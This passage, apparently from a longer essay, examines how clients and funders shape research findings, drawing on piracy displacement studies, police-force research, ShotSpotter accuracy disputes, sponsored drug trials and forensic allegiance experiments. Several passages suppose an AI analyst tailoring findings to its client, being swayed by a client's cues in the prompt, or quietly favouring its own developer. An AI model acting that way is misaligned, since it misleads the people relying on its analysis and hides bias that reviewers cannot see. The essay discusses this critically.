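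Neither side was commissioned in the way the restaurant lobby's economists were. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf acknowledge money from a foundation and a university fund. They also filed a brief defending file-sharing companies in the Supreme Court's Grokster case in 2005, two years before their article appeared (Chronicle of Higher Education, quoted in Klein 2008, *File Sharing Controversy*). Liebowitz thanks the Center for the Analysis of Property Rights and Innovation, which he heads, for financial support. A commenter on Gelman's blog alleged that record companies fund the centre, but the exchange there did not confirm it.

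### Two summaries of the piracy research

In their 2016 article, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf report that a typical study finds a displacement rate of about 20 percent, or two lost sales for every ten pirated albums. They infer that other changes in the industry must have mattered a great deal. *The Metric is the Message*, a review by Liebowitz, concludes that most estimates attribute the entire fall in record sales to file sharing.

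These summaries are compatible because they describe different quantities. Suppose that sales fall by 80 million albums while people download the equivalent of 400 million. If 20 percent of those downloads displace a sale, they account for all 80 million lost sales. A file-sharing company would quote the 20 percent displacement rate, and a record label would quote the 100 percent of the decline that downloads explain. The displacement rate alone doesn't show that other causes were important, because the number of lost sales also depends on how much people downloaded.

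Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also changed their verdict slightly without changing their estimates. In 2007 they emphasised that file sharing's effect on sales was indistinguishable from zero, but in 2016 they described the same article as showing that piracy was one reason for the fall in sales, though not the biggest.

### The European Commission's piracy study

The European Commission commissioned its own study from Ecorys, a Dutch consultancy, on how online infringement affects legal sales and how much infringers would be willing to pay. The resulting report, *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2015), draws on a survey of nearly 30,000 internet users in Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, France, Poland and Sweden.

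| Type of work | Change in legal consumption per 100 illegal uses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0 | Not robust; more concert visits offset fewer physical sales |
| Films and TV series | −27 | Not robust |
| Books | −38 | Statistically insignificant |
| Games | +24 | Not robust |
| 100 recent top films, first viewing | −40 | Statistically significant |

The first four estimates rely on instruments, such as whether a person also pirates other kinds of work. For the top films, van der Ende and colleagues asked people which of 100 hits from the previous three years they had seen, and how. They could then compare the same person's viewing of different years' films. Suppose someone watched five of one year's films legally and five illegally, then watched ten of another year's films illegally and none legally. The extra five illegal viewings appear to have replaced five legal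 ones. This comparison removes stable differences in how much people like films, but not the effects of changes in a person's life, such as losing a job. Van der Ende and colleagues estimated a loss of about 5 percent of current sales of recent top films.

They found no robust statistical evidence that infringement displaces sales, except for these films. They added that this did not mean piracy had no effect.

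The report did not reach the public for more than two years. Most of these dates come from CopyBuzz's *EC Diagnosed with © 'Ostrich Syndrome'*, an openly partisan account:

- January 2014: the Commission publishes the award of the contract, worth €369,871.
- May 2015: Ecorys delivers the final report.
- 14 September 2016: the Commission proposes a new copyright directive. CopyBuzz found no trace of the study in the impact assessment.
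- 22 September 2016: two Commission economists post a paper that uses the survey's data on films.
- 27 July 2017: Reda, a member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, requests access to the study.
- September 2017: Reda publishes a copy, and the Commission officially publishes the report on the 22nd.

The economists' slides, *Movie Piracy and Displaced Sales in Europe* (Herz and Kiljanski, 2016), report that each illegal first viewing reduced legal first viewings by about 0.42, and that piracy reduced film sales by about 4.4 percent. Kiljanski was also the Commission's named contact on the Ecorys report. The slides mention that the survey covered people's media consumption and that the analysis focuses on films, but they do not give the results for music, books or games.

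Reda told TNW (2017) that the Commission had ignored the study "except for the part that suited their agenda". A Commission spokesperson denied that the Commission had hidden it and, according to WIPR's *European Commission denies hiding results of piracy report*, said the study "did not conclude that piracy isn't harmful" and that its results for anything other than the top films were inconclusive.

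The spokesperson was right about the statistics. Reda wrote that, recent blockbusters aside, there was "no evidence to support the idea" that infringement displaces sales, which makes inconclusive estimates sound more reassuring than they are. Publishing the film result also made scientific sense, because it was the most reliable one. But for a year, officials presented evidence of harm from a survey whose other results the public could not see. A legislator who read only the film paper would have learned nothing false but would still have had a misleading picture of the research.

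Nobody has established why the Commission held the report back. Reda at first thought it might have got lost when the department was reorganised. Whatever the reason, the Commission, as the client, shaped the public record without changing any estimates. No test of the analyst could have revealed this, because Ecorys reported the unhelpful results along with the helpful one. A contractual right to publish would have given the researchers a remedy.

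Three of the same researchers later worked on the *Global Online Piracy Study* (Poort, Quintais and colleagues, 2018), which Google financed. Google owns YouTube, one of the services the proposed directive targeted. The study reports that illegal use in Europe had fallen since 2014 while spending on legal content had risen. Comparing the two studies can't show whether the researchers tailored their findings to the client, because the year and the mix of countries changed along with the client.

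### AI training and the market for human work

The companies that build AI analysts are parties to the current copyright dispute. Authors have sued Anthropic, Meta and other developers for training models on their books without permission. Under American law, the outcome depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original work, and the two sides have tended to measure different kinds of harm.

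CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, commissioned a forecast from the consultancy PMP Strategy. The forecast, published in December 2024, was that generative AI would put 24 percent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. It compares the whole profession's future income with a projection without generative AI, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about how quickly people will switch to machine-made music. In Kadrey v. Meta, Meta relied on an expert who analyzed whether its models had reduced sales of the plaintiffs' own books and found no such effect. That finding does not contradict the forecast, because a model could leave those sales unchanged and still flood the market for new novels.

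The courts and the US Copyright Office have disagreed about which kinds of harm count. In May 2025 the Copyright Office said that harm can include dilution, in which large numbers of AI-generated works compete with human works of the same kind. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard the Meta case, also accepted dilution in principle, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of it. Two days earlier, in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup had rejected the argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create competing works. Both judges declined to count the fees that authors might have earned by licensing their books for training, though the Copyright Office was more willing to consider them.

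A publisher might now ask an AI analyst to estimate this harm. The model's developer would benefit from a low figure, even though it isn't the client and the prompt never mentions it. If training had biased the model in its developer's favor, the bias would be part of the error shared by the estimates for all clients, which comparing those estimates can't reveal. Comparing models from different developers would help only if some of those developers had no stake in the answer, and many of the leading ones face similar copyright claims.

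Any bias on copyright could also run against a model's developer, since a developer worried about appearing self-serving might train its model to lean that way. Allen and Peterson's experiment was about hospital mergers and Alizadeh and colleagues' was about immigration, so neither can show whether a model favours its own developer on copyright.

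## Policing: race in police shootings and gunshot detectors

In the piracy dispute, a record label and a file-sharing company could each have quoted a correct figure, because the figures measured different quantities. Research on race and American police shootings has the same problem. In 2020, it led a team of psychologists to retract a study, though they still defended its calculations.

The measured racial disparity in police shootings depends on the benchmark. Black people made up 26 percent of those whom police shot dead in 2015 but only 12 percent of the population. Because most of the dead were armed, some researchers compare deaths with each group's share of violent crime, and the disparity then disappears or reverses. The population comparison measures the risk that a Black resident faces. The crime comparison comes closer to measuring whether police treat people differently once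 a violent encounter is under way, although crime figures are only a rough guide to who has such encounters.

### The 2019 study of fatal shootings

Johnson, Tress and colleagues (2019), in *Officer characteristics and racial disparities in fatal officer-involved shootings*, tried to avoid choosing a denominator. They contacted all 684 police departments whose officers had fatally shot someone in 2015 and assembled data on 917 people killed (501 white, 245 Black and 171 Hispanic). They predicted each civilian's race from other facts about the civilian, the officers and the county.

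When more of the officers who fired were Black, the person killed was more likely to be Black. This link largely disappeared once the model included county characteristics, probably because officers and civilians come from the same local population. Each racial group's share of the county's homicides explained 44 percent of the variation in the race of the person killed, and its share of the county's population explained 43 percent. The two measures were too closely correlated to include in one model. The paper's summary for lay readers mentioned only crime. A police union would probably also have emphasized crime, and a civil rights group would probably have emphasized population, with no change to the analysis.

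That summary also contained the sentence that caused most of the trouble, which stated that white officers were no likelier than their colleagues of other races to shoot civilians from minority groups. That claim is about how likely police are to shoot a Black or Hispanic person, but the study had instead estimated how likely a person fatally shot by police was to be Black or Hispanic.

Knox and Mummolo, two political scientists, set out the difference in *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence*. By Bayes' rule, with other circumstances held fixed:

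Pr(shot | minority civilian, white officer) = Pr(minority civilian | shot, white officer) × Pr(shot | white officer) ÷ Pr(minority civilian | white officer)

Johnson and colleagues had data on only the first term on the right. The other two depend on how often officers meet civilians and whom they meet. Suppose white officers in a county fatally shoot ten people, Black officers there also fatally shoot ten, and five of each ten are Black. The study's method would find no difference between the two groups of officers. But if the white officers had 1,000 encounters with Black civilians and the Black officers had 5,000, the white officers killed Black civilians at five times the rate per encounter. Adding controls for crime doesn't make up for the missing data on encounters.

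Knox and Mummolo had a similar objection to another of the paper's results. After controls, a person whom police shot dead was 6.67 times less likely to be Black than white, and Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that there was no anti-Black disparity. The figure compares how many Black and white people police killed, so it is weak evidence about disparity unless police encounter Black and white civilians equally often.

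The paper's limitations section did include warnings that the analysis covered only fatal shootings and that a disparity is not the same as bias. Anyone who read only the summary would have been less well informed.

### Correction, retraction and the objections

The study appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). The journal first rejected Knox and Mummolo's critique but accepted it on appeal, according to Princeton SPIA (2020), the public affairs school at their university. It printed the critique as a letter in January 2020. In April it printed a correction that replaced the disputed sentence with one about the race of people fatally shot and added a statement that the findings still stood.

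Knox and Mummolo called the correction inadequate in a statement to Retraction Watch, which published *A study finding no evidence of racial bias in police shootings* (2020). The paper had also claimed that hiring more diverse officers was unlikely to reduce racial disparities in shootings, and the correction did not change that claim. Knox and Mummolo were right that it needed correcting too, because predicting what a different officer would have done requires the same missing information about encounters.

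On July 6, six weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, the researchers asked the journal to retract the paper. Cesario and Johnson (2020) explained in *Statement on the retraction of "Officer characteristics and racial disparities"* that they had been careless in describing what could be inferred from their data, and that people had continued to use the paper to argue that Black and white Americans were equally likely to be shot. They still considered the data and statistical approach valid for the question they had tested.

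The statement cited two articles by Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. She had also cited the study in testimony to Congress. Within two days the researchers had removed the references to her and added that the retraction had nothing to do with politics, "mob" pressure or dislike of the people citing the work, as Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020) reported.

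Mac Donald replied in *I Cited Their Study, So They Disavowed It* that she had never claimed the two groups were equally likely to be shot. She argued that differences in violent crime explain the disparity, and said she had quoted the paper's conclusion word for word. If so, "misuse" is a harsh term, since the faulty wording was the researchers' own. She also warned that when scientists disown unpopular findings, politics determines what counts as knowledge.

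Quillette's *If The Findings Detract, You Must Retract* (2023) raised two more objections to the retraction. First, an expert panel that the journal commissioned had found no fabricated data and no statistical error serious enough to warrant retraction. Second, nobody had campaigned against a 2019 paper by Menifield, Shin and Strother that summarised a similar analysis in almost the same faulty words. Quillette argued that the only conspicuous difference was that conservatives had used the PNAS paper in political debate, and concluded that the retraction was purely political.

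That conclusion is too strong for a comparison of two papers. They appeared in journals of very different prestige and drew different lessons for policy, as Quillette itself notes. The PNAS researchers also requested their own retraction, and the faulty inference appeared in more than one sentence, because the main text repeated the claim about hiring. Still, the comparison suggests that critics look harder at a paper when their opponents are citing it. The same could easily happen to commissioned research, where the other side has more reason to check the findings it dislikes than the ones it can use.

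### Fryer's encounters and the people missing from them

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, by the economist Fryer (2016), used some of the data that Johnson and colleagues lacked, including records of encounters in which nobody fired a gun. In about five million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, Black and Hispanic civilians were more than 50 percent more likely than white civilians to experience force. After adjusting for 125 variables, Fryer still found odds about 18 percent higher for Black civilians. The gap was much larger in a national survey in which civilians described their own encounters, with odds about 2.8 times as high for Black respondents.

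Fryer's results for shootings were different, so a police department and its critics could each accurately quote a different part of his paper. He compared police shootings in Houston with a sample of arrests for offences where lethal force was more likely to be justified, such as assaulting an officer or resisting arrest. Black suspects were 27.4 percent less likely to be shot at than suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Fryer concluded that he had found no racial difference in shootings.

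Fryer acknowledged that, apart from the national survey, his data came from a select group of police departments, which may have cooperated because they had little to fear. He compared this to studying hiring discrimination using only firms that volunteer their personnel files. The restaurant lobby's choice of payroll records in New Jersey raised the same kind of doubt.

Almost all of Fryer's results involve a less visible selection, because they describe only people whom the police had already stopped or arrested. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, showed that this can hide bias even from an analyst with excellent control variables. Being stopped is a post-exposure variable, meaning one that the supposed cause (here the civilian's race) can itself change. AI analysts can be misled in the same way when a dataset contains such a variable.

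Suppose officers see 300 Black and 300 white civilians in matching situations. For each group, 100 situations are serious, such as a fight, and 200 are minor, such as someone reaching into a pocket. Officers stop everyone in the serious situations, but in the minor ones they stop all the Black civilians and none of the white ones. They are also quicker to use force against Black people.

| | Serious | Minor | All stops |
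|---|---|---|---|
| Black civilians stopped | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Force used on them | 50 (50%) | 20 (10%) | 70 (23%) |
| White civilians stopped | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Force used on them | 40 (40%) | – | 40 (40%) |

In identical situations, officers used force on 70 Black civilians and 40 white ones. But officers also stopped Black civilians needlessly, and most of those stops ended without force, which lowered the share of stops involving force. An analyst with only the totals would find that police used force in 23 percent of stops of Black civilians and 40 percent of stops of white civilians, so officers would appear biased against white people.

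How much of the force was discriminatory depends on what is being estimated. If the 300 Black civilians had been white, officers would have let 200 of them walk past and used force on 40 of the rest, so 30 of the 70 uses of force were due to race. A second estimate assumes that officers had to make all 300 stops anyway. If they would then have used force on 5 percent of white civilians in the 200 minor situations, that adds 10 to the 40, and the number due to race falls to 20. The first estimate includes the harm from biased stops, while the second covers only what officers do after a stop. A city defending itself in court would prefer the lower figure, and the people suing it would prefer the higher one.

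### How much bias the New York records could hide

Police records don't show which stops were discriminatory, so Knox and colleagues estimated the share from other studies. In one, Goel, Rao and Shroff found that New York stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime 3.8 percent of the time for white suspects and 2.5 percent of the time for similarly situated Black suspects. If the stops of Black suspects that would have happened regardless of race had the white success rate, and the discriminatory stops found nothing, then discriminatory stops made up 1 − 2.5/3.8, or about 34 percent, of stops of Black suspects. If discriminatory stops sometimes found evidence, the share must be higher. A second study, using a different method, implied 32 percent, and Knox and colleagues used that lower figure.

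New York police used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in those years. The conventional analysis implied that about 10 percent of these incidents, roughly 75,000, would not have happened if the civilians had been white. The corrected analysis put the share at 39 percent, or roughly 307,000 incidents.

The 39 percent also rests on assumptions. It assumes that officers record every use of force and never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass. It also assumes that force is at least as likely in stops that officers would have made regardless of race as in discretionary ones, and that the control variables capture every other relevant difference between the encounters. Knox and colleagues defend these assumptions reasonably well, but someone who doubts that a third of stops were discriminatory will also doubt the corrected figure.

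They also found an ordinary mistake in Fryer's analysis of the more severe kinds of force. He dropped encounters that had involved only milder force instead of counting them as encounters without severe force. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8 percent of all uses of force from the data. A careful reader of the code could catch this error but not the missing white pedestrians, because they never entered the database.

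The reanalysis covers non-lethal force in New York, so it doesn't overturn the Houston result on shootings. The same worry applies in Houston, though, because officers have some discretion over whether to arrest a person for resisting.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defended a narrower use of such records. They argued that an analyst can measure discrimination in a later decision, among the people who reached it, even if an earlier decision was biased. This requires that, among people who reached the later decision and have the same recorded facts, knowing a person's race does not help predict how the decision-maker would treat them if their race appeared different. They call this condition subset ignorability.

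In the invented example, an analyst can see the bias only if the records mark each stop as serious or minor. The analyst can then compare the serious stops alone, where the figures are 50 percent against 40. The minor stops allow no such comparison because none of them involve white civilians.

The condition is most plausible when the decision-maker relies on documents that the researcher can also read. Gaebler and colleagues' main example was prosecutors, who decide on charges largely from a case file. An officer on the street reacts to tone, movement and growing suspicion, and records little of that. Knox and colleagues call a similar assumption untenable for police stops, largely for this reason. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, since part of their disagreement is over whether a study should count the harm done by the stop itself.

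### Gunshot detectors in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that listens for gunfire and sends police to its apparent source. Chicago was one of its largest customers. In 2021, two organisations published figures on the system that seemed impossible to reconcile.

The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law firm that opposed the system, examined the city's emergency dispatch records from July 2019 to April 2021. It found that 89 percent of the deployments that ShotSpotter prompted turned up no gun-related crime, and 86 percent led to no report of any crime. Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy that the company had hired, reported an accuracy rate of about 97 percent.

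The Center measured what police found when they arrived. Real gunfire can leave nothing to find if the shooter has gone, the bullets hit nobody and the casings are lying in a dark yard. Edgeworth counted the errors that police customers across the country had reported to the company. An officer who finds nothing usually can't tell a false alarm from a shooter who has left, and so has little reason to report an error, which means that unreported false alarms are counted as successes.

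Both calculations can therefore be correct. Out of 100 alerts, police might find evidence of a gun crime after 11 and report 3 as errors, leaving 86 that nobody can classify. The Center's headline counts those 86 as failures, while Edgeworth's method counts them as successes. Neither figure measures the share of alerts that came from gunfire, which could be almost anything between the two.

The Center's figure is still more useful to a city deciding where to send its officers, because a patrol that finds nothing takes the same time whether or not someone fired a gun. Edgeworth's figure would matter more to a city checking whether the company had met its contract's accuracy terms.

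Chicago's Office of Inspector General, which had no stake in the contract, examined about 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police records showed evidence of a gun-related offence in 9.1 percent of them, close to the Center's result. This supports the Center's arithmetic, but the office measured much the same thing, so its result does not show that Edgeworth was wrong about accuracy. The office also found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. In those cases, the alerts affected who appeared in the stop records.

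Later evaluations measured outcomes. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after Chicago police districts adopted the system, officers took longer to reach emergency callers, apparently because they were busy answering alerts. In Kansas City, Missouri, the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues found that police collected more ballistic evidence where the microphones were installed, but that shootings did not fall. Even a highly accurate detector could have both of these results. Chicago switched its system off in September 2024.

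The question "Does the gunshot detector work?" is as vague as "employment among low-paid workers". An AI analyst with the city's files could answer it with the share of alerts that nobody reported as wrong, the share that led to evidence, the delay in responding to other calls, or the change in shootings. If it gave the vendor the first figure and a civil rights group the second, it would have tailored its finding even though both calculations were correct. A reviewer who reran the code would reproduce both figures, and would notice the problem only by comparing the two reports or by comparing the question with the quantity estimated.

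## Sponsored research and hired experts

The disputes over minimum wages, piracy and policing became well known because the two sides disagreed. They are a poor guide to how often a client's interest affects a finding, because commissioned studies that reach the conclusion an independent study would have reached get little attention. A better approach is to collect many studies of similar questions, sort them by who paid and compare their conclusions. A statistical association between who paid for a study and what it concluded is called a funding effect.

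### Drug and device trials

Medicine has the most evidence, because most trials declare their funders and many are similar enough to compare. In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues updated the standard review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. It covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials.

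Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 percent of sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 percent would draw favourable conclusions. The difference is real, but about a third of sponsored studies would still not favour the product.

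Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83. That comparison includes only six papers, but it suggests that some of the favourable conclusions came from how the results were written up.

A reader would not have spotted the problem using standard quality checks. The Cochrane review found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment.

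Sponsored studies don't always report larger effects, however. One counterexample is a meta-analysis of animal research, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. A plausible reason is that overly optimistic animal results can lead a company to waste money on human trials.

### Passive smoking, food and central banks

The most lopsided result comes from a 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The reviewers were all summarising much the same published research, so this comparison comes closer than the drug trials to holding the data fixed. But reviewers weren't randomly assigned to funders, and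 a tobacco company would naturally approach someone who already doubted the harm.

The evidence on nutrition research is less clear. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, cite a 2007 analysis of nutrition articles by Lesser and colleagues as showing that industry-funded studies were seven times more likely to reach a favourable conclusion than an unfavourable one, compared with studies without industry money. That figure is an odds ratio, which looks much larger than a ratio of probabilities (a risk ratio) when most studies are favourable anyway. In 2016, Chartres, Fabbri and Bero pooled eight reports on nutrition research and found a risk ratio of 1.31 (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72). This is about the same size as the effect for drugs, but it narrowly misses statistical significance.

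*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviews 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients and reports no significant association between funder and conclusion. However, 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials (80 percent) had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 trials with other declared funders (64 percent). The ratio is 1.26, not far below Cochrane's figure for conclusions, and with only 11 trials in one group, the review had little chance of detecting a difference of that size.

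Economists have found a similar pattern where the interested party is a public body. In quantitative easing, a central bank buys bonds with newly created money to lower long-term interest rates. Central banks both carry out the policy and employ many of the people who evaluate it. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of the policy's effects in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. Central bankers' papers reported larger effects on output and inflation than academics' papers did, and described them in more positive language. According to a Cato Institute summary, every central-bank paper found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did.

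Fabo and colleagues also found that central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output later had more successful careers, and a survey of central banks showed that management was substantially involved in producing research. Both findings would make sense if researchers learn what their employer wants, but also if the best researchers get promoted and happen to use models that give large effects.

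Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek objected in 2022 that some of these results lose significance in regressions that give less weight to extreme estimates. Fabo and colleagues answered in SUERF's *Fifty shades of QE* (2023) that the pattern is robust, and their chart shows a longer tail of large output effects among the central bankers' papers. They defended keeping the extreme estimates at full weight because many came from influential papers in good journals. That seems reasonable for studying what central banks have told the public, but it is less convincing for comparing a typical central bank economist with a typical academic. The estimated size of a funding effect therefore depends on the regression specification.

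### Technology companies and the people who study them

Research on social media and AI depends on companies for data as well as money. Recent studies of this dependence mostly count ties between researchers and companies, without measuring whether the ties changed any findings.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They counted a tie if any author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their employees. By that measure, 49 percent of the articles had a tie that the journal's rules would cover, but only 20 percent included enough information for a reader to identify one. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie. The definition is broad, since a grant from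 Google counts even if the article is about Facebook.

The ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of it experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms' structure spreads content. A company would presumably prefer research that focuses on its users' mistakes rather than its design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that industry money caused the difference. If it did, the literature could be slanted even if every article in it was sound.

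In natural language processing, the field that produced language models, Bosten and Kleinberg found at least one industry-affiliated author on 28 percent of 58,687 papers published since 2000, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They did not examine what the papers concluded. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reported that one influential article, which had called for AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence, did not list company affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors. The article later included a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not identify those affiliations. Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article's position, so they had more reason to check its authors than those of articles they agreed with.

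In *Will Economists Fall into the Trap of "Money and Data"?*, a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, Keynes (2026) describes leading economists working with or for AI laboratories, partly because the laboratories hold detailed records of how people use AI. She doubts that a laboratory would be as keen to support research showing that its products make work more exhausting as it would be to support research showing that they help entrepreneurs. Economists she spoke to were cautiously optimistic. One argued that the grants on offer are too small to make a leading academic distort or withhold a result, and Anthropic's chief economist said that committing to a method in advance prevents his team from hiding bad news about jobs.

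### How a funding effect can arise without tailoring

A funding effect can arise even if every analyst is perfectly even-handed, because sponsors influence so much before and after the analysis.

A company may sponsor trials only of drugs it has good reason to think are better. It may also compare them with weak alternatives. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reviewed 157 trials in leading medical journals and found that industry-funded trials were more likely to compare the drug with a placebo or with nothing. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites work by Rochon and colleagues on trials that compared unequal doses. In most of those trials, the sponsor's drug was given at the higher dose. An analyst given data from such trials would correctly report that the sponsor's drug did better.

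Sponsors can also leave bad results unpublished, and withholding only a few can produce a funding effect. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug that is no better than its rival, and by luck five come out in its favour. It publishes those five and three of the others, leaving two unpublished. Of its published trials, 63 percent are favourable, compared with 50 percent for independent researchers who publish everything. The ratio is 1.25, almost the same as Cochrane's 1.27.

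Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, controlled for one of these explanations, that companies back better drugs, by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. According to Drug Discovery News, a drug still appeared 49 percent more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial. ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded alone and in one of three others. Chance could explain that difference because there were so few other trials, so the evidence for the effect comes from the full set of 509.

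Oostrom found that publication bias explained an important part of the difference, and that preregistration, in which researchers publicly record a trial and its planned outcomes before it starts, may prevent it. The observable features of the trials did not explain the difference. Her comparison is much cleaner than a simple count, but each trial had its own patients, so the data still changed with the sponsor.

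The evidence that results depend on who analysed the data is weaker still. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 93 percent of trials where only industry employees analysed the data and in 87 percent of the rest, a gap that chance could explain. The difference was clearer between trials funded only by industry (92 percent) and those with mixed funding (80 percent).

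The remaining explanation is that clients choose sympathetic researchers, or that researchers choose sympathetic clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose death penalty cases they would accept. Most (68 percent) would work for either side or the court. Another 9 percent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty more strongly. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Some experts therefore do select clients in this way. The minimum wage institutes could likewise approach economists whose views they already knew.

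### The same files for the prosecution and the defence

In 23 Texas trials of sex offenders, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues found that experts for the prosecution had given higher psychopathy scores than experts for the defence. But lawyers had picked those experts, and may have chosen ones whose views already suited their side. To rule this out, the researchers randomly assigned 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to the prosecution or the defence in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

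The participants believed they were doing paid consulting work. They first trained for two days on two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has a maximum score of 40 and requires judgements such as whether a person is "glib". The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending, has a maximum score of 12 and requires less judgement. About three weeks later, the participants returned to score case files for $400.

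Before scoring any files, each expert spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013) describes his remarks as mildly partisan. He told the defence group that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending", and the prosecution group that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. He hinted at future work to both groups. All the experts then scored the same files from real past cases.

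The prosecution's experts gave higher scores than the defence's. The effect sizes in the table come from *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024). The effect size *d* is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The last column converts *d* to the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert, assuming bell-shaped distributions. With no effect, the chance would be 50 percent.

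| Instrument | Effect size (*d*) | Chance that the prosecution's expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65 to 73% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54 to 62% |

The PCL-R range covers the three main cases, where the gap averaged about three points. A fourth offender scored so low that there was little room for a difference. On the Static-99R, a stricter instrument, the gap was statistically significant in at most one case. The stricter scoring seems to have given the experts less room to favor the side that hired them, although it did not clearly eliminate the effect.

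Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairings, whereas normal measurement error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent. That comparison probably exaggerates the lawyer's influence. The 3 percent figure applies only if experts agree as closely as they do in research settings, but these experts disagreed widely even within one side. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35. A three-point gap with an effect size of 0.7 implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With that much scatter, the prosecution's score would be more than six points higher in roughly 16 percent of pairings even if the lawyer had no influence. So the allegiance effect perhaps doubled the share of such pairings,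 which is still serious when a court may decide whether to confine someone indefinitely.

The experiment shows that the assignment caused the gap, but it has several limits:

- There was no neutral group, so the results can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.
- The lawyer's side, his remarks and the hint of more work all came together. Morgan (2013), in *Psychology Study Questions Merit Of Expert Testimony In Trials*, reports that the researchers did not know whether money or an unconscious process was responsible.
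- The pressure was weak by courtroom standards. Real experts may work with a lawyer for months and collect their own information. The gap in the Texas trials was larger (*d* = 1.03), although selection could explain part of that.
- The effect is an average. The two sides' scores overlapped heavily, and the researchers found nothing that predicted which experts would be swayed.

In follow-up surveys, which the researchers describe in a project report on Grantome, the experts agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field but mostly thought it affected other people. Older clinicians suspected younger ones, and those in public service suspected those in private practice.

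Later experiments give mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students to the defence, the court or a lawyer supporting the prosecution in a fictional child abuse case. The assignment did not significantly affect how credible they rated the child's statement, but the defence's experts emphasised evidence against the statement more than the prosecution's did. Most participants were not practising court experts and had no future work at stake, which may be why the ratings did not differ significantly.

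### What carries over to an AI analyst

The prompt is the AI analyst's equivalent of the lawyer's 15-minute briefing. The lawyer never asked for a particular score, but his remarks about offenders were belief cues, and a client can write similar remarks above the payroll data without thinking of them as pressure. The AI analyst may be more exposed to this influence than the experts were, because everything the AI knows about the case often comes from the client.

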